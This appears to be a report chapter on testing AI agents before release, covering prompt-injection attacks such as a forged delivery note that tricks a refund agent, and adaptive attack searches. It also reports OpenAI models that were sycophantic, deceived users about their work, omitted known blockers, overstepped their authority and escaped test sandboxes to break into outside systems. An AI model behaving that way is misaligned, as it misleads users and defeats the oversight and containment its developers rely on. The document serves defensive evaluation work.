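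The two scores determine whether a finding is critical, high or medium. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check her own code, but a critical one if she named a target. The shop can use the second question almost unchanged, by asking what a thief would still need. A thief using the delivery-note attack would need only an order number, so the security lead grades it critical.

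Testers repeat an attack to see how often it works. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an image generator for gender stereotypes, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

The shop runs the delivery-note attack 30 times on the frozen version, and it succeeds 21 times. At that rate, three trials have a 97% chance of including at least one success, so the gate can test for the attack with only three. An attack that works only 20% of the time needs 14 trials for a 95% chance, which would use almost a quarter of the gate's capacity.

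At Microsoft, the red team reports weaknesses and the product team designs the fixes. The video component's team updated it and also cut it off from the network to limit the damage from another fault of the same kind. The shop's change to the refund tool is similar because it still works if the agent treats the forged note as genuine.

The retest needs attacks that the engineers haven't seen, because they may otherwise fix only the wordings they were shown. OpenAI has a similar problem when it trains models to resist attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections. The researchers ranked a set of its attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. On a smaller scale, the shop's testers can write 24 rewordings of the delivery-note attack,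 show the engineers 12 and keep the other 12 for the retest. Those 12 then join the nightly battery.

The retest should also include ordinary requests. When Nasr and colleagues added a filter called Protect AI to an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 39%. A fix can create a new weakness too, so Microsoft attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models over several rounds.

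With the shop's fix in place, a judge that checks only for payments will pass the regression case even if the forged note fools the agent every time. The case would still detect a change that loosened the refund tool's restrictions, but not a prompt change that made the agent easier to fool. The shop therefore records both payments, which block the merge, and rejected attempts to pay, which produce a warning.

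Before storing the case, an engineer runs it on the frozen version, where it should fail, and on the repaired one, where it should pass. If it passes on both, whoever shortened the attack probably removed the part that made it work.

A large campaign produces more successful attacks than a team can usefully keep, so the team can cap the number it keeps to stop one popular technique from filling the test set. To build a benchmark, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* filtered the successes with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and scenario, 4,700 in all. Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine and ended with 2,679.

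### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

One of their methods was an automated search. A language model proposed variations on an attack, and a second model gave each one written feedback and a score from 1 to 10. The search then built new variations from the promising ones, trying up to 800 per scenario. The table compares this search with a single fixed attack on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and messaging tasks.

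| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | 15% | 90% | 81% |
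| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A team that used only this attack would have seen eight perfect scores, even though the search succeeded in about half to four-fifths of scenarios.

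The comparison exaggerates the gap for a battery like the shop's, which has 1,500 probes instead of one template. The search also had up to 800 tries per scenario. But the number of tries probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues gave two automated attackers the same number of tries. The one that received feedback on its earlier failed attempts succeeded more often than the one that made independent attempts.

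Stored attacks can work well for a time. Those from the 2025 contest succeeded on the first attempt in 20–60% of scenarios, depending on the model. For most models, they succeeded within ten attempts in nearly all scenarios. They also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest.

By July 2026, OpenAI had a model, GPT-5.6, that resisted all the human attacks from Dziemian's contest when Wallace and colleagues replayed them. The automatic judge reported one success, which a person found to be a mistake. GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios and succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% on several sets of attacks and tasks kept out of its training.

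OpenAI was testing its own model, without the other safeguards in its products. It had chosen many of the hardest attacks because they had worked before, so the results don't estimate how often GPT-5.6 fails in use. They do show that a model can pass every stored human attack and still have weaknesses that a new search for attacks will find.

### People and programs

The human contests show that people can break almost any agent, but few test whether a program would have done as well. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) make that comparison in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, using 400 days of records from Crucible, a website of hacking puzzles that their company runs.

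| Study | Participants | Targets | Result | How success was judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | 1,674 | 30 puzzles | Automation solved 69.5%, manual work 47.6% | The participant obtained a secret code |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 | 22 models, 44 scenarios | Over 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts | Automated judges, with experts for appeals |
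| Nasr and colleagues | Over 500 | 10 models, 5 defences | At least one person succeeded in each of 29 compared scenarios | Code, with people for appeals |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 13 models, 41 scenarios | 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts | Code for the action, a model for its concealment |

The 29 scenarios in the study by Nasr and colleagues give the most direct comparison of human and automated testing. Together, the participants succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program whose results vary considerably between runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two people succeeded in fewer than the program did.

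A crowd can succeed even if most of its members have very little chance. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of breaking a well-defended agent. The chance that at least one person succeeds is 95% among 300 people working independently, but 6% among the shop's six testers. A public contest in which attackers broke every agent therefore poorly predicts what a small internal campaign will find.

The study by Mulla and colleagues appears to show the opposite, but its automated group includes work that was partly manual. Its success rates are based on combinations of a user and a puzzle, and a combination was classed as automated if it involved any use of a script. Of the 347 automated combinations, 187 also involved manual work. These succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for scripts alone.

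Persistence may explain part of the difference. Automated sessions averaged about 473 attempts, and manual sessions averaged 8. To train their classifier, the researchers initially labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, so someone who lost interest after five tries counted as a manual failure. People who could write a script were probably also more skilled, although they had more reason to write one when a puzzle was hard.

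The puzzles suited automation because each had one known goal and gave a clear signal when the participant reached it. One script failed 613 times before a slightly misspelled name got it past a chatbot guarding a database. But in another puzzle, a person needed only 12 attempts and succeeded by presenting the forbidden request as part of a guessing game.

Prizes also affect the results. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, shorter successful attacks earned more points, and the shortest in each challenge won $200, so participants had a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked. The 2025 agent contest offered $171,800 in prizes, partly for the total number of successes, so participants could gain by trying a working attack on other models. A company that wants its testers to find different weaknesses should pay for each distinct weakness.

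The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per session. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the published overall rate is 12.7% because it counts sessions, in which a participant could try more than once. Per session, attacks planted in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

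A team shouldn't judge a fix by comparing its testers' success rates before and after. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 28.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without the Spotlighting defence and 43.7% with it. Spotlighting may have made the model more vulnerable, but it seems more likely that different people took part or that participants had improved their attacks.

By 2026, automated attackers could match or beat people at writing attacks for existing scenarios. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from Dziemian's contest, removed the human attacks and asked language models to write new ones against GPT-5.1. With a single attempt, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people had. It did better when it could test its attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did best. OpenAI had trained GPT-Red against its own earlier models, perhaps including GPT-5.1, so GPT-Red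 may have had an advantage it would lack against another company's model.

The researchers add that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never try. This explains much of the apparent conflict between the studies. In the contest, someone had already chosen the harmful action and where the hostile text would go, so only the wording was left to find. The shop's tester had to discover that strangers could edit the delivery note and that the agent would read it.

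A program could probably have carried out the second half of her attack, which succeeded by imitating the shop's log entries. GPT-Red used much the same trick in a trial on a working vending-machine agent, where it posed as a trusted administrator. A program with access to the shop's code and tracking page might also find the opening, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Adaptive attacks in the nightly battery

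Human testers' advantage over a nightly battery is that they choose each attempt based on the last, which some programs can now do too. They don't necessarily make more attempts. *Automated AI Red Teaming at Scale*, an online course, assumes that a skilled tester can try 50 attacks an hour. At that pace, six people working 35 hours a week would make 21,000 attempts in two weeks, the same number as the shop's battery makes in 14 nights.

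The strongest attacking models are too expensive for the shop to build. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) distinguishes programs that train an attacking model from those that search for attacks with an existing one. Trained attackers often work poorly on models other than the ones they trained against. GPT-Red partly overcomes this by training against many models, but according to the paper, that takes about as much computing as fine-tuning a frontier model.

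Searching is much cheaper. The search used by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100–200 tries, and successful searches typically took between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. The shop could give ten scenarios 150 tries each, for a total of 1,500 trials. That is as many as the nightly battery runs, and the shop would also have to pay for the models that write and score the attacks. This is too much to add every night but would fit on Sundays, in place of the newly generated attacks the shop runs now.

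An ordinary language model may be enough to write the easier attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red at first on ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, but stalled on the harder ones. If the shop's search finds nothing, the agent may be safe or the attacker may be too weak. The shop can check by running the same search on the version that still trusted the delivery note. If the search doesn't break that version, finding nothing on the new one is little evidence that the new one is safe.

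The Sunday result is too noisy to use as a blocking rate. If the search breaks two of the ten scenarios one week and four the next, chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about three times in ten. The result is more useful as a source of new cases. Before storing one, an engineer replays it on the previous release. If the attack succeeds there too, no recent merge introduced the weakness.

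Ten successful attacks may all use the same technique. *AutoPI* (2026) therefore measures how often an attacker succeeds separately from how many different techniques it succeeds with. Its program turns a benchmark of fixed attacks into an adaptive one, and uses a list of techniques to direct the search towards different kinds of attack. The shop could report both numbers, and should give a new technique more attention than another rewording of a known one.

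Other parts of a campaign are harder to automate. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgment because the field has no standard measure of success. People still have to decide which harms matter and whether an unfamiliar result is one of them. GPT-Red could change only one tool response or a few files at a time, which ruled out many attacks that combine several parts of a system. It also had less training on images, long conversations and requests for harmful content.

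The shop's testers can therefore spend less of their two weeks rewording known attacks and more of it testing the tracking page, the staff tools and the connections between them. The Sunday search can then target each new opening they find.

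## Case reports from development teams

Experiments and contests measure how well a test finds faults, but a gate's effectiveness also depends on what the team does with the result. A few developers have published accounts of real release decisions. The useful ones describe which tests ran, which could stop a release and who made the final decision.

### Thirty-eight runs of one gate

The longest record is in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* by Maiorano (2026), who also planted faults in a ticket-sorting application. Maiorano followed a marketing assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for four weeks before its launch. Each time developers merged a change, a script ran a set of test scenarios on the new build in a *staging environment*, a private copy of the product. The 38 runs covered more than 20 internal releases. The set grew from 59 to 133 scenarios as the developers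 added failures they had found while using the assistant and attacks they had written. One attack was an instruction to act as a database administrator and print a secret key.

The script calculated five measures and chose one of three outcomes. It chose PROMOTE if every measure met its threshold and ROLLBACK if at least one fell below 70% of its threshold. Otherwise, it chose HOLD and sent the build to the engineers for a decision.

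| Measure | Needed for PROMOTE | ROLLBACK below | Range in 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 80% | 56% | 91.5–100% |
| Context kept over a conversation | 90% | 63% | 100% every time |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | Under 15 seconds | Not stated | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | 95% | 66.5% | 96–100% |
| Evidence coverage (answers citing a source where they need one) | 80% | 56% | 50–100% |

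The gate promoted 36 builds, rejected two and held none. The two rejections came in the first two runs, when only half of the answers that needed a source cited one. Task success was 100% in both runs and the safety score was 97%, so neither measure would have indicated a problem.

By the third run, evidence coverage had risen to 100%. Maiorano doesn't explain what changed. The check looks for signs of a citation in the answer or its records, so the rise could have come from a repair to either the check or the assistant. The number of relevant scenarios may also have been small, since later scores of 86% and 90% match 6 out of 7 and 9 out of 10. Still, coverage had been 88–95% in trials before the study, so a real fault is the more likely explanation.

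Maiorano then removed one measure at a time and recalculated the decisions. Without evidence coverage, the gate would have promoted both "severe" failures, and Maiorano concludes that this measure was the best at exposing serious regressions. But a build counts as a severe failure in this analysis only because the full gate rejected it. The full gate rejected both builds for their evidence coverage, so removing that measure was bound to get them promoted.

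Removing the safety measure changed no decisions. The safety score was also identical across runs with the same number of scenarios: 97% in all nine runs with 59 scenarios, 98% in all four with 88, and 96% in all eight with 106. Scores for an application with random outputs would normally vary a little. Fixed rules may have blocked the same attacks every time, or the score may have depended on something other than the assistant's answers.

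The score may also have covered the whole test set rather than attacks alone. The percentages fit such a count (57 of 59, 86 of 88 and 102 of 106), and Maiorano supplies a separate recalculation restricted to adversarial tests. If the score did cover the whole set, ordinary scenarios would have diluted any failure. For example, if ten of the 59 scenarios were attacks and all ten succeeded, the safety score would still be 83%, and the gate would hold the build instead of rejecting it.

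The 95% threshold allows one safety test in twenty to fail, although Maiorano describes it as "near-zero tolerance" for safeguard failures. The gate rejects a build outright only when more than a third fail. In the shop's nightly battery of 1,500 attacks, the 95% threshold would allow 75 to succeed. That limit may suit a marketing assistant whose failures are mostly wrong or unwelcome answers, but it is far too loose for an agent that pays out money.

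The published pseudocode needs a correction before anyone copies it. It counts higher values as better for every measure, including response time, so it would reject the fastest builds and hold the others. As written, it would have promoted none of the 38 builds, so the real gate evidently handled response time correctly.

The timings are more useful to other teams. Runs with 59 scenarios took a median of four minutes, runs with 133 took about 13 minutes, and each extra scenario added roughly six seconds. At that speed, the shop's 60 probes would finish well within its ten-minute limit, and its 1,500 nightly probes would take two and a half hours.

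Task success tended to fall over the four weeks, which Maiorano attributes to harder scenarios. The detailed results support this, since the score dropped from 100% to 94.2% when the set grew from 59 to 86 scenarios. It returned to 100% over the next four runs, probably because the developers repaired what the new scenarios had exposed. They could also have been fitting the assistant to those particular scenarios, and only testing it on a fresh set could distinguish the two explanations.

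The gate ran after the merge, so it couldn't keep a bad change out of the main version. It served one product at one company, and the product had no outside customers yet. Maiorano reports that no promoted build led to a later rollback, but only the same gate could have triggered one.

### Two people and a model check the gate

Maiorano also compared the gate's verdicts on individual answers with those of two people and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged 60 answers, 40 that the gate had passed and 20 that it had failed, without seeing its verdicts.

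The model agreed with the gate on 38 answers, or 63%. Since both accepted most answers, chance alone would have produced about 58% agreement. *Cohen's kappa* (κ), which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.13, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement.

According to Maiorano, the gate and the model checked for different things. Of the 20 answers the gate failed, 16 arrived too late and 4 involved an error in routing or in extracting a figure. A reader can't see either problem from the text alone, and the model accepted 13 of the 20. Low agreement is therefore expected from two checks that complement each other.

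That is convincing for those 13 answers, but less so for the other nine disagreements, in which the gate passed an answer that the model rejected. The reasons for rejection included answers that broke off early, invented product features, stock replies to specific questions and replies in the wrong language. The gate was supposed to catch several of these faults, but every failure it recorded in this sample concerned speed or internal processing.

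The two people were more lenient than the model, but their ratings gave little support to the gate's verdicts. The published agreement figures imply that one of them rejected 6 of the 40 answers the gate had passed, and the other rejected 4. The second person accepted 90% of the answers the gate had passed and 90% of those it had failed, so the gate's verdict was unrelated to that person's judgment of the answers.

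These errors could have changed release decisions. Average task success over the 38 runs was 97.9%. If the model's rejection rate held for every answer the gate passed, the true success rate would be about 76%, below the 80% threshold. Using the two people's rejection rates instead, it would be 83% or 88%. A sample of 40 is too small to establish the true rate, but it shows that a build can clear a threshold by a wide margin because the check misses a class of fault.

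The study also has no example of engineers weighing a borderline result, because no build was ever on HOLD. OpenAI has described two such decisions, which had opposite outcomes.

### The GPT-4o update that testers doubted

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first post on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It published a longer review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

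OpenAI had run automated evaluations of the candidate's skills, personality and general usefulness. Experts had also spent time talking to it, and a small share of users had tried it in an *A/B test*, which compares two versions on live traffic. Safety evaluations could block the launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, which it used more to track progress than to stop releases. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

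The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said its behavior felt slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". In its review, OpenAI attributes the decision to "we" without naming who made it.

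The A/B test was weaker evidence than it must have seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests partly measure how often users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update had also added those clicks to the model's training signals. OpenAI believes this helped make the model more agreeable. The model was trained partly to win users' approval and then got it in the test, so the test was poorly suited to revealing the problem. The shop would run the same risk if it judged its support agent by customer ratings, because both honest customers and thieves would like an agent that grants refunds too easily.

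The individual changes had also looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. According to its early assessment, they may have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI had tested the combined model too, but it had no test for the behavior that went wrong.

The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem from user feedback and internal signals. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the earlier version. The entire review process had missed a problem that became clear within two days of live use. A quick rollback limits the damage from failures that tests miss, but it doesn't help anyone who took bad advice over the weekend.

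OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if it had only rough measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned early trials with volunteers in some cases.

The new rule would probably have stopped this update, but it is harder to judge how many good updates it would also block. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch, and it didn't report in its review how often experts had felt uneasy about versions that turned out well. If experts have doubts about most candidates, a rule that always followed those doubts would block most of them. Testers could make their doubts easier to weigh by recording them before seeing the scores, along with the conversations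 that prompted them.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra release that tests stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, in that it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also overstepped its authority by continuing tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

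This regression against a baseline stopped a model that had improved in other ways. Jain described the difficulty as a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when the work gets hard. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy, so a gate that tested only for persistence would have passed it.

OpenAI mostly just tracked deception in early 2025, but later gave it as one of its reasons for cancelling a release. This change fits the promise it made after the GPT-4o update. By then, though, OpenAI was also under other pressure to cancel. Its agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, and it had just paused training of its most capable models. In the statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment but gave no number,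 so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

OpenAI's next decision makes the bar harder to identify. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its model for the hardest projects. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's summary of its safety tests, which says the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, covers this behavior in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

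So the replacement was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting honestly, at least in this respect, and OpenAI released it. The lapse may have been milder than in GPT-6.1 Astra, or OpenAI may have relied on other safeguards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) points out that the release came days before the stock-market debut of its rival Anthropic, so commercial pressure may also have played a part. OpenAI evidently doesn't block every regression in honesty. If GPT-6.2 Astra becomes the baseline, the next model can omit just as much without appearing to get worse.

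The same tests found that the new models had become easier to jailbreak. OpenAI responded by adjusting what the models refuse, which thezvi considers a partial fix. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better under test than in use, a pass is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use, and comparing it with an older model that recognised fewer tests is misleading.

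OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the release, describes a more formal process. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The first review matters because employees can give an agent real work and real access months before any customer sees it.

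### A customer-service company's attack success rate

The case closest to the shop's comes from ASAPP, which sells AI agents for customer service. ASAPP (2026) announced in May that it uses Promptfoo to run automated attacks on its systems, covering more than 50 types of vulnerability, and tracks the attack success rate for each model update. The attacks include poisoned documents, attempts to extract one customer's data in another's session, and attempts to get an agent to make unauthorized commitments.

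These would be sensible tests for the refund agent. But ASAPP's announcement includes no success rates, number of trials, threshold for blocking a release, or example of a release that the tests delayed. The company could be recording a higher success rate after every update and shipping anyway, or it could have a strict gate that it chose not to describe.

ASAPP also says it uses automated graders to reduce human bias. The studies of safety judges found that such graders have biases too, and the company gives no error rates for its own. Its head of security claims that the system finds and fixes weaknesses automatically in real time, but again gives no example. Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems* repeats the announcement almost word for word, so it adds no independent support.

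A buyer could ask for the results of one update, including the rates before and after, the number of trials, the rule in force and the decision that followed. Until ASAPP publishes such results, the announcement is evidence of little more than a company seeing a market for continuous adversarial testing.

### Keeping agent tests away from real systems

Teams running any of these tests assume that a failure will stay inside the test. In the summer of 2026, that assumption proved wrong at two of the leading developers. CBS News reported that two models OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests.

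Adversarial tests are especially exposed to this problem because they are designed to make an agent do something forbidden. If the shop ran the "colleague" probe against its live payment system, a failed test would issue a real refund. The nightly battery runs at two in the morning with nobody watching, and it would repeat the mistake for every successful attack.

A test can also have weaker safeguards than the product. In *Path to Astra*, a post about preparing its next model, OpenAI said the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, judging by later tests. Developers have good reason to test a model without its usual filters, to learn what it would do if the filters failed, but they then need another way to contain it.

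OpenAI first responded by isolating its test environments more thoroughly, according to Fortune (2026). By November, it was training its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI describes three nested barriers. A *sandbox* limits what the model's programs may do, a *virtual machine* separates them from the underlying computer, and network controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet. The company also has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape, which amounts to adversarial testing of the test environment.

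An incident on 20 September shows why the shop no longer relies on isolation alone. An agent in training that was supposed to be offline found a gap involving *DNS*, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to query a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. Because an alarm that waits for a person is too slow for an unattended job, the shop's nightly run should stop itself when an agent tries to contact an address that isn't on its list of allowed addresses.

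A customer-support agent is much less capable than the models in these incidents, so the shop doesn't need three layers of barriers. But it does need to keep live passwords and payment keys out of the test job, fill the test database with invented customers, and block every outgoing connection except the one to its model provider. Emails and refunds should go to stand-ins that record what the agent tried to do. An attempt to reach a blocked address then counts as a test result, just like a rejected attempt to pay.

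Isolating a test environment makes it less realistic. The delivery-note attack works through the shop's tracking page, so tests run without a copy of that page could not have found it. The shop can copy the page and let its testers edit notes there, but it can't copy the outside web. A program that searches for attacks will find only those that work through the parts someone has copied.

### Missing comparisons and unpublished cases

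None of these cases has a comparison group. Nobody outside OpenAI used GPT-6.1 Astra as a released product, so nobody knows how much harm the cancelled release would have done. The same is true of every blocked release, because blocking it removes the evidence that would show whether the block was necessary. The number of rejections doesn't show whether a gate works either. A gate that rejected 5% of builds at random would also have stopped about two of Maiorano's 38, and no later incident would have shown the team that those rejections were wrong.

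A month without reported problems after a release is just as ambiguous, because the gate may have worked, the change may have been harmless, or nobody may have noticed the fault yet. To tell these apart, a team could run a new gate for a while so that it blocks only confirmed zero-tolerance failures, then check whether the changes it flagged caused more problems than the others. None of the companies here reports having done this.

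The cases are also far from a random sample. OpenAI had to explain the GPT-4o update because it had already reached the public. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra made the company look careful while it was being criticized for its agents' break-ins, and ASAPP was advertising a product. Maiorano's record is less selective because it includes all 38 runs and the unflattering comparison with human readers, but it covers a single product chosen by the person who designed the gate.

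The cases missing from the published reports are mostly dull. A team that switches off its gate after a month of false blocks has little reason to write about it, and neither does a team whose testers doubted a release that then went well. Because those cases are missing, readers can learn from the published ones how a gate fails or succeeds, but not how often.

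## Surveys and studies of code repositories

Researchers and journalists surveyed many companies and examined the code of many projects in 2025 and 2026, but none of their studies measured how many teams run a pull-request gate, a nightly battery and a pre-release campaign. Most of the surveys covered *evaluation*, meaning any test of whether a system does its job, and had no questions about hostile inputs. A company that checks only the accuracy of its product's answers therefore counts the same as one that runs adversarial tests on it every night.

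### Systems that passed and then failed

The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed companies about agent testing several times in 2026, and *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports the June results from 157 companies. Half of them had released an agent or language-model feature in the past year that passed internal evaluations and then caused a failure customers saw. A quarter had seen this happen more than once. Only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation, and the most common complaint, from 29%, was that evaluations matched real outcomes poorly.

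The 50% is a share of companies, so it doesn't mean that half of tested releases fail. If each release that passes has a 2% chance of failing a customer, a company that makes 35 such releases a year has a 51% chance of at least one such failure. The survey also has no comparison group of companies that released similar features untested, so it can't show how many failures the tests prevented.

Three later surveys produced quite different figures.

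| Survey (2026) | Allow some production changes on automated results alone, or are building towards it | A tested system later failed |
|---|---|---|
| June, 157 respondents | 66% | 50% |
| July | 75% of those with autonomous agents | Just under half |
| August, 140 respondents | 56% of those with autonomous agents; 47% of all | 61% of those that test before deployment |
| October | 24% already allow it | 42% of those that test before release; about half of these failures reached customers |

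The August figures come from *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), and the October figures come from *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026).

The rise in failures from 50% to 61% may be due to chance. If nothing had really changed, two samples of this size would still differ by at least 11 points about one time in 18, even if all 140 August respondents tested before deployment. The June figure also seems to cover every respondent, including any that ran no evaluations and so had nothing to pass.

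The October result is harder to reconcile with August's. If about half of the 42% had a failure that reached customers, the rate is around 21%, roughly a third of August's 61%. The surveys cover the previous 12 months, so most companies that could report a failure in August could still report it in October, and the real rate among the same companies could hardly have fallen that far in two months. Either the question changed or VentureBeat surveyed a different mix of companies. Kota also gives 42–52% as the usual range across these surveys, which excludes the August figure.

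### Releasing on automated results alone

VentureBeat's articles paraphrase the question about production changes in two ways. According to the June article, companies deploy changes to their agents without human review, while the later ones report that agents push changes to production themselves. The shop would fit the first description if it released a new version of its refund agent whenever the nightly battery passed, and a coding agent that alters other software would fit the second. The wording matters just as much here because a company could easily allow one practice and forbid the other.

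The share that allowed such changes or was building towards them seems to have risen from 66% in June to 75% in July, then fallen to 56% in August. With 157 respondents in June, the nine-point rise would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if July had about 275 respondents or more. The June figure also appears to cover all respondents, while the July and August figures leave out companies without autonomous agents, so the rise may not be real. If 16% of respondents had no such agents in June, as in August, the comparable June figure would be 79%, and the share would have fallen in both later months.

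The 19-point fall from July to August is too large to be sampling noise. About 118 August respondents worked at companies with autonomous agents, so the fall would be statistically significant unless July had fewer than about 26 such respondents. Plumb reports that the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%, which was also significant.

That calculation assumes both groups were random samples of the same companies, but each month's respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*, another article on the June survey, advises readers to treat the survey's results as directional rather than precise.

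Plumb checks whether the two groups differed in their share of people with the final say over AI purchases, who made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. These buyers were more willing than the others to remove human review, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. Among these buyers, the share willing to remove human review fell from 88% to 61%.

Another of her figures suggests that the groups differed in other ways. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in one month. A summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* describes a similar jump a month earlier, when the share that fully trusted automated evaluation nearly tripled while the failure rate hardly moved. It seems more likely that different companies answered each month than that so many large companies changed their tools and opinions within weeks.

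Respondents' plans also changed more than their practice. Between June and August, the share building towards unreviewed changes fell from 33% to 20%. The share already allowing them fell from 34% to 27%, a drop that could easily be due to chance, and was 24% in October. So about a quarter to a third of respondents already allowed some changes without human review, and this result is steadier than the headline figures.

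According to Kota, those companies reported far more failures that their tests had missed. Removing the reviewer may have let more failures through. But a company that releases many agents has more chances to fail and more reason to automate its approvals, so automated approval and missed failures would be correlated even if reviewers caught nothing.

VentureBeat's closest question to adversarial testing was which single investment in reliability would grow most over the next year. In July, 16% of respondents chose "safety and policy evaluation", which includes testing whether an agent refuses when it should, and 11% chose it in August. Human review was the most popular answer both times, at about 30%. Because the question was about expected growth, a company that already tests heavily and one that has never tested could both have chosen something else.

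### How teams evaluate agents in live use

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents. They received 306 responses between July and October 2025 and analysed the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. They also interviewed 20 teams with such systems.

Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods. Of these, 74% used human review, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for human review runs from 57% to 86%. Respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% includes everyone who used human review at all, although the researchers write in their abstract that these respondents depend "primarily" on it.

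This human review is mostly different from a pre-release campaign, because it doesn't require anyone to play the attacker. Experts check whether answers are correct, and in live use they often approve an agent's proposed action before it is carried out. Some teams send experts a judge's low-confidence cases, along with a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

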